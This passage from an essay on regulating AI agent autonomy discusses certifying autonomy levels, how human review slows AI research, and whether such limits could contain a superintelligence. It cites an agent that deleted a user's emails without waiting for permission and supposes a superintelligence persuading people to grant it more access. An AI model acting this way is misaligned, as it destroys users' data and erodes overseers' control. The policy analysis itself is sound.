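Feng and colleagues suggest regulating autonomy more directly. An outside body, such as a government agency or nonprofit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer would need to renew the certificate if the agent got new tools or moved to a new environment. Moving Yue's agent from the test inbox to her real one might have required a renewal.

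In the proposed test, evaluators would give an agent tasks without help, then add help until it succeeded. The test's weakness is that it measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it will wait for permission when it could continue alone, as Yue's agent could when it deleted her emails.

### Limits and superintelligence

Limits on autonomy could delay superintelligence if they apply to agents that do AI research. Suppose agents complete a stage of research in one day, and people then take a day to review it. The review doubles the total time. If the agents become ten times as fast but the review still takes a day, the stage takes 1.1 days instead of 0.1, or 11 times as long. As agents get faster, a review of fixed length slows research by a larger factor, and a company gains more by dropping it.

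This delay could give alignment researchers time to catch up. Beaumont describes a wider industry push to slow the development of more autonomous systems until safety measures are ready. But OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days. A useful delay would need to last much longer and include OpenAI's main competitors.

The other answer is that these limits wouldn't restrain a superintelligence. People who approve an AI's plans have to understand them well enough to reject bad ones, and a superintelligence could propose plans that no person could evaluate. It might also persuade people to give it more access. Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some control over AI with human-level general ability, but their view doesn't show that this is possible.

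A superintelligence that obeyed strict limits would also lose much of its value, because people who approved only what they fully understood would have to reject many of the ideas that made it worth building. To approve those ideas on trust, they would need to know that its aims were safe, which is what superintelligence-focused alignment is meant to establish.

Limits can still be useful against the weaker agents that might help build a superintelligence. People can understand more of those agents' work than of a superintelligence's, and a login without permission to delete files stops an agent from deleting them even if it has forgotten its instructions. So there is a case for adopting limits now even if they couldn't contain a superintelligence later, though a company that relied on them alone would be unprepared for one.
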